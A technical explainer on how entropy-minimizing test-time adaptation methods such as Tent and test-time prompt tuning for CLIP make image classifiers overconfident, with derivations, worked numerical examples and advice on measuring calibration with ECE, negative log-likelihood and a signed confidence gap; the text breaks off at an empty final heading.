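# Calibration and overconfidence after entropy-minimizing test-time adaptation

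## Calibration, entropy and adapting a classifier to unlabelled test data

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model, or its outputs, on unlabelled test data while the model is in use. It is needed when a classifier (a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes) receives inputs unlike its training data, such as foggy scenes, images from a degraded sensor, or sketches when it was trained on photographs. Accuracy drops, and ordinary retraining is impossible because the new images have no labels yet. A popular method uses the model's own predictions as the training signal. Each prediction is a probability distribution over the classes, and entropy measures how spread out that distribution is. Entropy minimization lowers this entropy by adjusting some of the model's parameters in gradient steps, which are small changes in the direction that reduces a chosen quantity (the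 loss).

Entropy-minimizing adaptation often raises accuracy, but it also raises the probability that the model attaches to its answers. That probability can affect decisions. A hospital may pass a case to a doctor when the model's diagnosis has a low probability, and a car may rely on its other sensors for braking when the camera system is uncertain whether the road is clear. These uses depend on calibration, which means, for example, that 80% of the predictions made with probability 0.8 are right.

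### Logits, softmax, entropy and temperature

A neural classifier with K classes ends in K unbounded numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that largest probability is the model's confidence. T is the temperature, a positive number that equals 1 unless somebody changes it. The entropy of the prediction is

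$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one class gets all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes get the same share. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, and natural logarithms, so that the maximum entropy is 1.10:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 |

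The first class is the predicted class in every row because dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes their order. Temperature therefore changes confidence but not accuracy. As T grows without limit, confidence approaches 1/K, and as T approaches zero, it approaches 1. Sharpening means raising confidence and lowering entropy, whether or not the predicted class changes.

### Measuring calibration

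The standard definitions come from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. A classifier has perfect calibration when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

We cannot check calibration directly on a finite test set, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two predictions share the same value. Instead, we sort predictions by confidence into $M$ bins of equal width and compute the share of correct predictions, acc($B_m$), and the mean confidence, conf($B_m$), in each bin $B_m$. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Perfect calibration gives the diagonal, and bars below it mean overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap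 may concern only a few inputs.

Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where n is the number of predictions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions that fall into two bins. In one bin are 600 predictions with mean confidence 0.90, of which 80% are right. The other holds 400 with mean confidence 0.60, of which 65% are right. The gaps are 10 points and 5 points, the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

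The model is overconfident in the large bin and underconfident in the small one. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's error, so the two errors add instead of cancelling, and ECE alone does not show their direction. Averaged over all 1,000 predictions, confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.74, so the net overconfidence is only 4 points.

Negative log-likelihood is the other common measure. It adds up, over the test inputs, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class:

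$$\text{NLL} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Many papers report the mean negative log-likelihood over inputs instead of the sum. An input contributes 0.11 if the model gave its true class a probability of 0.9, 2.30 if it gave 0.1, and 4.61 if it gave 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. The negative log-likelihood is lowest in expectation only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. It reflects both accuracy and calibration, whereas ECE tries to isolate calibration, and it needs no bins.

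Networks can be badly calibrated before anyone adapts them. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5 points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, against 4.9 points for an old five-layer design with worse accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all later logits by a single number T, chosen to minimize negative log-likelihood on labelled examples that the model did not train on. This reduced the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3 points. The procedure assumes that the labelled examples and the test data come from the same distribution.

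### Tent: adapting on a stream of batches

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), short for test entropy, made entropy minimization a standard tool for deployed classifiers. It adapts a model without access to its training data. Wang and colleagues observed that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates on CIFAR-100-C, a version of CIFAR-100 with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. This observation compares different inputs, but the method also relies on the assumption that lowering entropy on the same inputs will reduce errors.

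Tent acts on the normalization layers that many image networks contain. Such a layer handles each channel (one of the parallel feature maps inside the network) in two steps. It first subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation σ, then multiplies the result by a scale γ and adds a shift β:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\bar{x} + \beta$$

In an unadapted model all four numbers date from training. Tent treats them as follows.

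1. It throws away the stored μ and σ, and freezes every parameter except the γ and β of each normalization layer. These make up less than 1% of the model.
2. When a batch of test images arrives, the forward pass computes a fresh μ and σ from that batch, layer by layer, and ends in predictions. The user gets these predictions.
3. The loss is the entropy of the batch's predictions. A backward pass computes its gradient with respect to γ and β, and the optimizer takes one step that lowers it.
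4. The next batch meets the changed γ and β. The loop runs for as long as data arrive.

In the online mode, each update therefore affects only the predictions for later batches, unless the operator runs a second forward pass on the current batch. In the offline mode, the model first adapts on the whole test set and then predicts all of it again. For ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate (the step size) of 0.00025. For other datasets, they used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001.

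With a single image, the entropy loss has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. Wang and colleagues rely on all images in a batch sharing the same γ and β to prevent this.

On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities, Tent reached 44.0% error online and 42.3% offline. Re-estimating μ and σ without any entropy loss gave 49.9%. On some benchmarks, most of the improvement comes from the new normalization statistics. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class counterpart, the unadapted model erred on 40.8% of images, new statistics alone cut that to 17.3%, and Tent's gradient steps cut it further to 14.3%. Tent can also increase error. When a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

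### CLIP's zero-shot classifier

Tent needs a network that somebody has already trained on the classes in question. CLIP, which its developers presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), does without that. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on pairs of images and captions so that the vector for an image lies close to the vector for its caption. A classifier then costs nothing more than a list of class names:

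1. Put each name into a text prompt such as "a photo of a dog".
2. Run the prompts through the text encoder, which gives one vector per class, the class's text feature. One run serves for every image.
3. Run the test image through the image encoder.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text feature, divide by a temperature τ, and apply the softmax.

This is zero-shot classification, since it uses no labelled examples of the task. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching a well-known network trained on the dataset's 1.28 million labelled images.

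The temperature here is part of the model and far from 1. CLIP's developers let training choose it, starting from 0.07, with a cap that stopped the logits from growing by more than a factor of 100. At inference τ is 0.01, which sits exactly at that cap. Cosine similarities live between −1 and 1 and usually differ little from class to class, so the factor of 100 decides how confident CLIP looks. Take two classes with similarities 0.25 and 0.22. A plain softmax would give the first class a probability of 0.51; with τ = 0.01 it gets 0.95. Small shifts in the text features can therefore move confidence a long way. (Some papers write the temperature as a multiplier, in which case the same setting appears as 100.)

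Accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. On ImageNet, the developers gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name, and another 3.5 by averaging the text features from 80 prompts.

### Test-time prompt tuning: adapting to one image

Since the prompt affects accuracy this much, one can tune it, and earlier work did so with labelled examples of the task. *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie et al., 2022) instead uses a single unlabelled image, the one that CLIP has to classify. The method, TPT, keeps both encoders fixed and adjusts only the prompt, which is represented as a short sequence of vectors that need not correspond to actual words.

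1. Start from the four tokens of "a photo of a".
2. Make 63 random crops of the test image and add the original, for 64 views.
3. Classify every view with the current prompt and compute the entropy of each prediction.
4. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, about six of them. A random crop may have cut out the object, and this step, which Shu and colleagues call confidence selection, is meant to drop such views.
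5. Average the probability vectors of the views that remain, and take the entropy of the average. With S for the set of remaining views,

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} p^{(i)}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{p}_k\log\bar{p}_k$$

6. Take one gradient step on the prompt to lower L, with a learning rate of 0.005.
7. Classify the image with the tuned prompt.
8. Put the prompt back to "a photo of a" before the next image. Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, state this reset explicitly.

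The loss in step 5, the marginal entropy, is the entropy of the average prediction, which differs from the average of the individual entropies. Suppose the model assigns all its probability to "crane" the bird for one view and to "crane" the machine for another. Each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is split evenly between two classes and has entropy 0.69. Minimizing the marginal entropy, as TPT does, therefore favours agreement between views as well as certainty within each.

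Because TPT resets the prompt for each image, a bad update harms only that image, and the order of the images has no effect. In Tent, an update persists and affects all later predictions. TPT requires more computation than plain CLIP, however, because it needs a backward pass for every image and must recompute the text features each time the prompt changes, whereas plain CLIP computes them once.

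With a mid-sized CLIP model, TPT raised average accuracy on four shifted variants of ImageNet from 57.2% to 60.8%. On ten other datasets, from flowers to satellite images, it raised the average from 63.6% to 65.1%, though accuracy on one of them, pet breeds, fell from 88.3% to 87.8%. On a smaller CLIP model, a second gradient step added 0.4 points, and further steps brought no significant gain. Shu and colleagues judged the method by accuracy. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) later measured calibration and found that TPT made it worse.

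### Why labels are missing

Temperature scaling, the obvious way to recalibrate an adapted model, is normally fitted on labelled examples, but test-time adaptation is used when the new distribution has none and predictions cannot wait for them. A temperature fitted to labelled examples from the old distribution may not suit the new one. The adapted model also differs from any model on which a temperature could have been fitted in advance, because Tent changes the model's parameters with every batch and TPT builds a new classifier for every image. Some methods choose a temperature without labels, but they have to rely on assumptions instead.

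### Entropy-based adaptation in 2026

A large literature now builds on Tent and TPT. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort the signals that can drive test-time updates into five families: entropy and confidence; agreement between augmented views or model copies; reconstruction of the input; pseudo-labels (the model's own predictions used as if they were true labels); and outside feedback, such as from tools or users. This scheme groups TPT with the augmentation methods, although its loss is an entropy.

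Niu and colleagues describe Tent as simple and needing little computation, but note that it relies on confident predictions on the new data usually being correct. When they are wrong, the updates reinforce the mistakes. The model can collapse under severe shifts or when the mix of classes changes. Many later methods try to choose better inputs to learn from. EATA skips unreliable and redundant samples, SAR combines a similar filter with updates that favour flat regions of the loss, and DeYO reweights samples by a score that depends on the shape of the object. Other methods, including COME and EATA-C, change the objective itself to account for the model's uncertainty.

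Models like CLIP also have this problem. According to *CAMA* (2026), corrupted images compress CLIP's image features, which biases its predictions, and plain entropy minimization then amplifies the bias until the predictions collapse. In their table of signals, Niu and colleagues recommend entropy for modest shifts, and only when the unadapted model is already reasonably well calibrated.

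## Why lowering entropy raises confidence beyond accuracy

Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, not on the true class, so a step that lowers it treats right and wrong predictions by the same rule. That rule follows from how entropy changes with each logit.

### The gradient of entropy with respect to a logit

A change in the logit $z_k$ moves every probability, because all classes share the denominator of the softmax:

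$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k} = p_j\,(\delta_{jk}-p_k)$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. Putting this into the derivative of the entropy gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_j \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_k}(\log p_j+1) = -p_k(\log p_k+1)+p_k\sum_j p_j(\log p_j+1).$$

The last sum equals 1 − H, since the probabilities add up to 1. What remains is

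$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H).$$

*Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) contains the same derivation and notes that the gradient acts on all classes at once, so it sharpens the whole distribution. *STARE* (2026), a paper on training language models, writes the gradient as $p_k(s_k - H)$, where $s_k = -\log p_k$ is the surprisal of class k. The entropy $H$ is the average surprisal, so the gradient is positive for classes with above-average surprisal and negative for classes with below-average surprisal.

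Gradient descent moves against the gradient. With step size η it adds $\eta\,p_k(\log p_k + H)$ to each logit, which is positive only when

$$p_k > \exp(-H).$$

A gradient step that lowers the entropy H raises the logits of classes with probability above exp(−H) and lowers the rest. For logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 0.832 and the threshold is 0.435, so only the first class is above it. A step of size 1 changes the three logits by +0.28, −0.14 and −0.14, and confidence rises from 0.665 to 0.752.

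More than one class can exceed the threshold. With probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, the threshold is 0.346, so the step raises the logits of both leading classes and lowers the third. The predicted class still gets the largest increase, because $p_k(\log p_k + H)$ is largest for the most probable class. A step taken directly on one input's logits therefore always raises confidence, unless all classes are tied and the gradient is zero, and it never changes the predicted class. *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023) also proves that the largest probability can rise, but it assumes that all the others fall, which is not true in the example above.

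If a step on one input's logits cannot change its prediction, Tent's accuracy gains must come from the parameters that all inputs share. An update that lowers the entropy of one image's prediction can change the predicted class of another through these parameters, and this change may correct a mistake or cause one.

The size of the entropy gradient also depends on the model's confidence p. With two classes and a logit gap z between them, the derivative of the entropy with respect to the gap is $-z\,p(1-p)$. This is zero at p = 0.5, largest in magnitude at about p = 0.82, and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1. A mistake made with confidence 0.82 therefore affects the parameter update more than one made with confidence 0.55.

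### Multiplying all logits by a constant

The cheapest way to lower entropy is to leave the ranking of the classes alone and make all logits larger. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), a paper about language models, gives the general rule for a small change $\Delta z$ in the logits. To first order, entropy changes by $-\text{Cov}(\log p, \Delta z)$, where the covariance weights each class by its probability. Now let the change be a small multiple of the logits themselves, $\Delta z = \varepsilon z$. Since log p equals z minus a constant, the change in entropy is

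$$\Delta H \approx -\varepsilon\,\text{Var}_p(z).$$

A variance is never negative, so scaling the logits up always lowers entropy unless they are all equal.

Doubling the logits 2, 1 and 0, which is equivalent to using a temperature of 0.5, raises confidence from 0.665 to 0.867 and lowers entropy from 0.832 to 0.441. Suppose the model produces these logits for 1,000 inputs and is right on 660 of them. Before the doubling, its confidence is within a point of its accuracy. Afterwards it is still right on 660 inputs, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about 20 points.

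Lowering entropy can also increase the negative log-likelihood. Entropy is the average negative log-likelihood the model would have if its probabilities were exactly right. Suppose they are right at first, so that the three classes are true in 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of cases. Entropy and negative log-likelihood are then both 0.832. Doubling the logits nearly halves entropy, the loss being minimized, to 0.441, but raises the negative log-likelihood by a fifth, to 0.993.

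Whether the logits grow in practice depends on which parameters the method updates. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, mention earlier work in which entropy minimization failed on a toy dataset because the logits grew. They argue that most test-time adaptation avoids this by keeping the model's final layer fixed. That seems too reassuring, because a fixed final layer still turns larger features into larger logits, and the scales that Tent trains can make the features larger. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, tracked the size of the logits while Tent adapted an ImageNet network to images with heavy artificial snow, and found that it grew rapidly. A growing part of the logits was also common to all images, which means that the predictions were drifting toward one dominant class. This is a direct measurement, though of only one network and one corruption,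 while Press and colleagues base their claim on the design of the methods.

### How a wrong prediction gets reinforced

Return to the logits 2, 1 and 0, and suppose that the second class is the true one. A label would push the second logit up. The entropy gradient pushes it down, because 0.245 is below the threshold. Repeating the step of size 1 on the same logits gives:

| Steps | Confidence in the wrong class | Probability of the true class | Entropy | Negative log-likelihood |
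|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.83 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.181 | 0.70 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.831 | 0.122 | 0.55 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.079 | 0.42 | 2.54 |

When the predicted label is wrong, every step lowers the entropy and makes the prediction worse. A real model adapts parameters that are shared across images, so its path will differ from this one, but the sharing also lets the error spread. If a model adapted with Tent labels a foggy picture of a truck "ship", the step that makes it more certain of "ship" also changes how it handles the next foggy truck. It then gives that image a higher probability of "ship", which produces another gradient in the same direction. Han, Yang and Kim (2026) call this a self-confirming bias in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*.

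Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, tracked calibration while Tent adapted to a stream of CIFAR-10-C images that all had the same corruption, Gaussian noise. Calibration error was three times as high for the final model as for the initial one, and it rose steadily when measured over a sliding window. Because the corruption stayed the same, the updates themselves are the likely cause.

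Learning only from predictions that were already fairly certain did not stop the feedback when Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, tried it with Tent on ImageNet-C snow at the highest severity. Without a filter, uncertainty dropped quickly and accuracy rose briefly before the model collapsed. Removing the highest-entropy images from the updates, at several cut-offs, left the same problems. One would expect this from the gradient, because the loss on the remaining inputs is still lowest when each gets a probability of 1 for some class, even if that class is the same for all of them. The filter also lets through confident mistakes.

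### Early success and later failure

The entropy loss does not depend on whether predictions are correct, so it is surprising that minimizing it improves accuracy. The usual explanation was that confident predictions are mostly right, so strengthening them helps. Press and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the correct predictions.

One experiment used ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, split into an adaptation set and a held-out set to measure accuracy. The researchers removed from the adaptation set every image that the unadapted model classified correctly, about 45% of the data. The model was also more certain about these images, and its predictions on them had an average entropy of 1.85, against 2.84 for the whole set. They then ran Tent for up to 1,000 steps on the remaining images, all of which the model had misclassified. Accuracy on the held-out set rose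 by 10.50 points, against 12.38 points with no images removed. Even after they removed all images whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses, the gain was 7.88 points.

So Tent does not need correct predictions to learn from. Press and colleagues looked for the cause in the embeddings, the vectors that the network computes for each image before its final layer. They followed a standard ImageNet network for 50,000 steps on three families of corrupted images, using two measurements:

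- The silhouette score, which is high when each embedding lies close to its own cluster and far from neighbouring ones.
- The shift distance, which is the average distance between the cluster centres of the test images and the matching class averages of clean ImageNet images.

The silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was improving and after it had begun to fall. The shift distance barely changed while accuracy rose, but grew markedly once accuracy fell. In that later phase, changes in shift distance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.79.

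On this account, entropy minimization clusters test images from a good starting point, because the trained network already places most of them near the right class average. Tightening the groups pulls many misplaced images along with their neighbours, which would explain why the initially wrong images were enough. After many steps the groups stay tight but move away from the places where the final layer learned to separate the classes. Press and colleagues compare the process to expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and updating the clusters. Unlike in expectation-maximization, the points also move, so nothing anchors them to the training data. The evidence for the account is correlational, and the geometric measurements cover only 16 broad classes, which contain about a fifth of the images.

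Press and colleagues measured accuracy and not calibration, but we can infer how calibration changes from the two phases they found. In the first phase, accuracy and confidence both rise, and the gap between them can shrink or grow. In the second, accuracy falls while entropy minimization continues to raise confidence, so the gap must widen. The number of steps before accuracy began to fall varied with the data, so no fixed step count is safe for every stream.

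The removal experiment's result also has limits. Chen and colleagues ran a harsher version on five networks, with the highest corruption severity and one image per update. They adapted only on images that the unadapted model had misclassified, then tested on all images. Tent averaged 21.7% accuracy, against 29.0% without adaptation, and beat the unadapted model in only 5 of 20 combinations of network and corruption type. Adapting on misclassified images can therefore work, as Press and colleagues found, but only if the initial model is good enough for the clusters to form around the right classes.

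Press and colleagues also used their clustering account to estimate accuracy without labels. If a dataset is well clustered from the start, adaptation should change few predictions. They adapt the model for 1,000 steps, record which of 1,000 fixed images change predicted class, and give more weight to changes in predictions that were confident at the start. They then convert the weighted total into an accuracy using a curve fitted on labelled clean and noisy ImageNet images. Over 23 datasets, the estimate differed from the true accuracy by 5.75 points on average and by 21.6 points in the worst case. Mean confidence, used as an estimate of accuracy, was off by 26.0 points. Mean confidence matches accuracy in a calibrated model, so an operator could look for overconfidence by comparing mean confidence with the estimated accuracy, though an error of several points is too large to detect a small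 gap.

### Test-time prompt tuning: adapting on crops, answering from the original

TPT resets its prompt for each image, so errors cannot build up over a stream, but it can still become overconfident in another way. Its loss is computed on a few selected views, while its prediction comes from the original image, which may not be among them. When it isn't, the prompt update changes the prediction's confidence only as a side effect.

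The gradient of the marginal entropy shows what the step does to each view. For a selected view i among n, with probabilities $p^{(i)}$ and the average prediction $\bar p$, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k^{(i)}} = -\frac{1}{n}\,p_k^{(i)}\Bigl(\log \bar p_k - \sum_j p_j^{(i)}\log \bar p_j\Bigr).$$

Minimizing the entropy of the average prediction raises the probability of the classes that the average favours. If two views have probabilities (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), their average is (0.6, 0.4), so the step raises the first class in both views, including the one that favours the second class. A step on a view's logits can therefore change its predicted class, which cannot happen when the loss is the entropy of that view's prediction alone. This helps when most of the selected crops are right. When they are wrong, because the object is ambiguous or the crops have picked up the background,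 the step moves the other views toward the same error and increases confidence in it.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* that, after standard entropy minimization, the class favoured by the augmented views differed from the class predicted for the original image in 20.9% of cases. In those cases, the loss had sharpened one class while the user received another. Adaptation lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for wrong ones, so it sharpened wrong predictions almost as much as correct ones. On a dataset of texture photographs, wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 0.609 after adaptation. These findings led Choi and colleagues to replace the loss.

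CLIP's low temperature, τ, then magnifies small changes in similarity. The odds between two classes are exp(gap/τ), where the gap is the difference between their cosine similarities. With τ = 0.01, each 0.01 increase in the gap multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. If τ had stayed at its starting value of 0.07, the same increase would multiply the odds by only 1.15.

Cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so TPT cannot inflate its logits by making the text features longer. It has to change their directions, but the changes can be very small. Turning a text feature about 0.6 of a degree toward the image raises their similarity from 0.25 to 0.26. The logits 2, 1 and 0 correspond to similarities 0.01 apart. Spreading these similarities to 0.02 apart raises confidence from 0.665 to 0.867, just as doubling the logits would.

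### When sharpening is right

Sharpening improves calibration when the unadapted model is underconfident. Suppose the model had been right on 87% of the inputs with logits 2, 1 and 0, instead of 66%. Its confidence of 0.665 would then have been about 20 points too low, and doubling the logits would have corrected it. The entropy gradient is the same at either accuracy because it depends only on the probabilities. It also does not vanish when confidence matches accuracy. At logits 4, 2 and 0, where the model would be calibrated, a descent step of size 1 still raises the top logit by 0.26, only slightly less than the 0.28 at the start. Unless something else limits the updates, an underconfident model becomes better calibrated at first and then overconfident.

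The argument assumes that logits can move freely while accuracy stays fixed, so it does not prove that every entropy step harms calibration. Real updates change shared parameters and can raise accuracy by more than they raise confidence. For example, if confidence rises from 65% to 75% while accuracy rises from 55% to 70%, the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5.

Han and colleagues provide figures that show how the balance can fall. They measured ECE at the highest corruption severity for a model without adaptation, with new normalization statistics only, with Tent, and with SAR:

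| Dataset | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10.18 | 4.85 | 5.49 | 4.79 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 17.71 | 8.32 | 8.93 | 8.31 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 16.17 | 13.66 | 13.82 | 13.72 |

Tent was better calibrated than the unadapted model on all three datasets, but the second column shows that the improvement came from the new statistics. The entropy steps then added between 0.2 and 0.6 points of calibration error. On CIFAR-10-C this was a small drawback, because the entropy steps also cut classification error by about 15% relative to new statistics alone. SAR's ECE was almost the same as that of the new statistics.

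These increases are small compared with the tripling that Nam and colleagues found, also with Tent on CIFAR-10-C, but the two studies measured the change differently. Nam and colleagues compared the first and last models on a single corruption, while Han and colleagues averaged over corruption types, which can hide a rise that comes late in a stream.

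## Measuring an adapted model's calibration, and what measurements show

The two results for Tent on CIFAR-10-C show how much a measured change in calibration depends on the comparison used. An adapted model's ECE is hard to interpret unless the evaluator has chosen a baseline, a set of bins, and which part of the test stream to measure.

### Which models to compare

Measuring how adaptation affects calibration requires labels, although adaptation itself does not. An operator can label a random sample of logged inputs afterwards. With 1,000 labels, a measured accuracy of 74% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With 100 labels, the standard error is 4.4 points, about as large as some of the effects described below.

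Three copies of the model should then run on the same inputs in the same order:

1. The unadapted model, with all its parameters and stored statistics from training.
2. A copy that normalizes with the mean and standard deviation of each test batch but takes no gradient steps. Running Tent with a learning rate of zero produces this copy.
3. The adapted model as users meet it. In Tent's online mode, the predictions to record are those from the forward pass before each update.

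Without a second copy of the model that gets the new statistics but no entropy steps, an operator might credit the entropy steps with an improvement that came from the statistics, as in the CIFAR-10-C figures from Han, Yang and Kim.

Vision transformers normally can't provide a copy in which only the normalization statistics are replaced, because they use layer normalization, which computes its mean and variance from one input at a time and stores neither. TPT needs only two copies, unadapted CLIP and the adapted model. It classifies the original image with a frozen image encoder, so any difference between the two must come from the prompt. For a method that predicts from an average over augmented views, it is useful to add a copy that averages the same views without any update.

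The baseline has to come from the same run as the adapted model, not from a published number. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) lists an unadapted ViT-B/16 transformer with 55.8% error on ImageNet-C at the highest severity in some experiments and 70.1% in others. The experiments follow different public code bases, which presumably load different pre-trained weights. The 14.3-point gap is larger than most reported gains from adaptation.

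### Accuracy, ECE, negative log-likelihood and the signed gap

Four numbers for each copy are enough to start with. Three are accuracy, ECE and the mean negative log-likelihood. The fourth is the signed gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat p_i - \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y_i]\bigr)$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the confidence of prediction i, and the indicator is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. A positive gap means overconfidence on average. In the earlier example with two bins, one overconfident by 10 points and the other underconfident by 5, the ECE was 8 points and the signed gap was 4.

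The signed gap adds up the same bin errors as ECE but keeps their signs, so

$$|\text{gap}| \le \text{ECE},$$

with equality when every bin errs in the same direction. If the two numbers agree and the gap is positive, the model is overconfident throughout. If ECE is much larger, the model is overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, and lowering all confidences together would help the former while hurting the latter.

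ECE can also stay the same when a model goes from underconfident to overconfident. Suppose a model is underconfident by 8 points in every bin before adaptation and overconfident by 8 points in every bin afterwards. Its ECE is 8 both times, but its confidence has risen by 16 points relative to its accuracy. A confidence threshold chosen for the unadapted model would now let through many more mistakes.

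Most papers report accuracy and ECE but not the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The size of that gap can't exceed the ECE, so the reported numbers still put limits on mean confidence. For example, a model with 46% accuracy and an ECE of 5 points has a mean confidence between 41% and 51%.

Negative log-likelihood is there to catch confident mistakes. Take 1,000 inputs, of which the unadapted model gets 740 right and the adapted model 780. Suppose adaptation does the following:

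- On the 40 corrected inputs, the probability of the true class rises from 0.2 to 0.8.
- On the 740 inputs that were already right, it rises from 0.85 to 0.93.
- On the 220 inputs that are still wrong, it falls from 0.10 to 0.01.

The first two changes lower the mean negative log-likelihood by 0.06 and 0.07, and the last raises it by 0.51, for a net increase of 0.38. Accuracy has gone up by 4 points, but the probabilities now describe what is in the images much less well.

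### Bins and sample size

An ECE without its bins is hard to interpret. Merging two bins never raises ECE, because errors of opposite sign cancel inside the merged bin. With a single bin, ECE equals the absolute signed gap, so the example above would have an ECE of 4 instead of 8. Published bin counts differ. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, use 20 bins of equal width, and Amin and Kim (2024), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms*, use 15. (UDA is unsupervised domain adaptation, the wider field of adapting models to new data without labels.)

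Small bins inflate ECE through chance alone. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a bin of 20 predictions with confidence 0.75 will differ from 75% by 7.6 points on average. With 500 predictions, the average difference is 1.5 points. ECE adds up these chance errors across bins.

Nam and colleagues, whose study is described above, compute ECE within each test batch and then average over batches. For batches of equal size, this average is never lower than the ECE of the pooled predictions, because errors in different batches can't cancel out. Their figures are fine for comparing methods under the same protocol, but they should not be compared with a pooled ECE from another paper.

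### Windows as well as pooled results

A single number for a whole stream can hide opposite errors. If a model is underconfident by 5 points in the first half of a stream and overconfident by 5 points in the second, its pooled signed gap is zero.

A mean over corruptions can hide a model's collapse. The ranked-entropy paper contains an example, though it concerns error rates and not calibration. Han and colleagues ran several methods through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C in sequence, without resetting the model in between. One method trained the model on its own pseudo-labels, which is closely related to entropy minimization. Its mean error was 61.2%, against 55.8% for the unadapted model. It beat the unadapted model on each of the first nine corruptions, but then the model collapsed, and its error on the remaining six was between 93.8% and 99.9%.

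Plotting calibration error over a sliding window would show when an adapted model collapses, but the plot should include the unadapted model because calibration changes even without adaptation. Nam and colleagues passed 15 corruption types through a fixed model and found that its calibration error in a sliding window fluctuated substantially as the corruption changed. The first 1,000 predictions and the last 1,000 both had an ECE of about 20 points, yet their reliability diagrams looked markedly different. An operator who plotted only the adapted model could mistake the effect of a change in corruption for damage from the updates.

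Windows are small, so ECE computed within them is noisy, as discussed above. If 1,000 predictions spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin holds about 67, and chance alone shifts a bin's accuracy by about 4 points. The signed gap and the negative log-likelihood need no bins and give steadier curves. ECE works better over longer stretches.

The test stream should also resemble the one in deployment, because the order of its images and its mix of corruptions can determine whether adaptation works. When Han and colleagues mixed all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, Tent's accuracy was 24.1%, below the unadapted model's 29.9%. At medium severity, Tent reached 70.2% on the same mixture, compared with 53.8% for the unadapted model. When the images arrived sorted by class, Tent reached 69.5% on fog but only 3.5% on snow, below the unadapted model's 15.8%. Calibration measured on a shuffled stream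 with one corruption therefore doesn't show how well calibrated the model will be on images from a camera that films the same few objects for an hour.

### Entropy minimization on image streams

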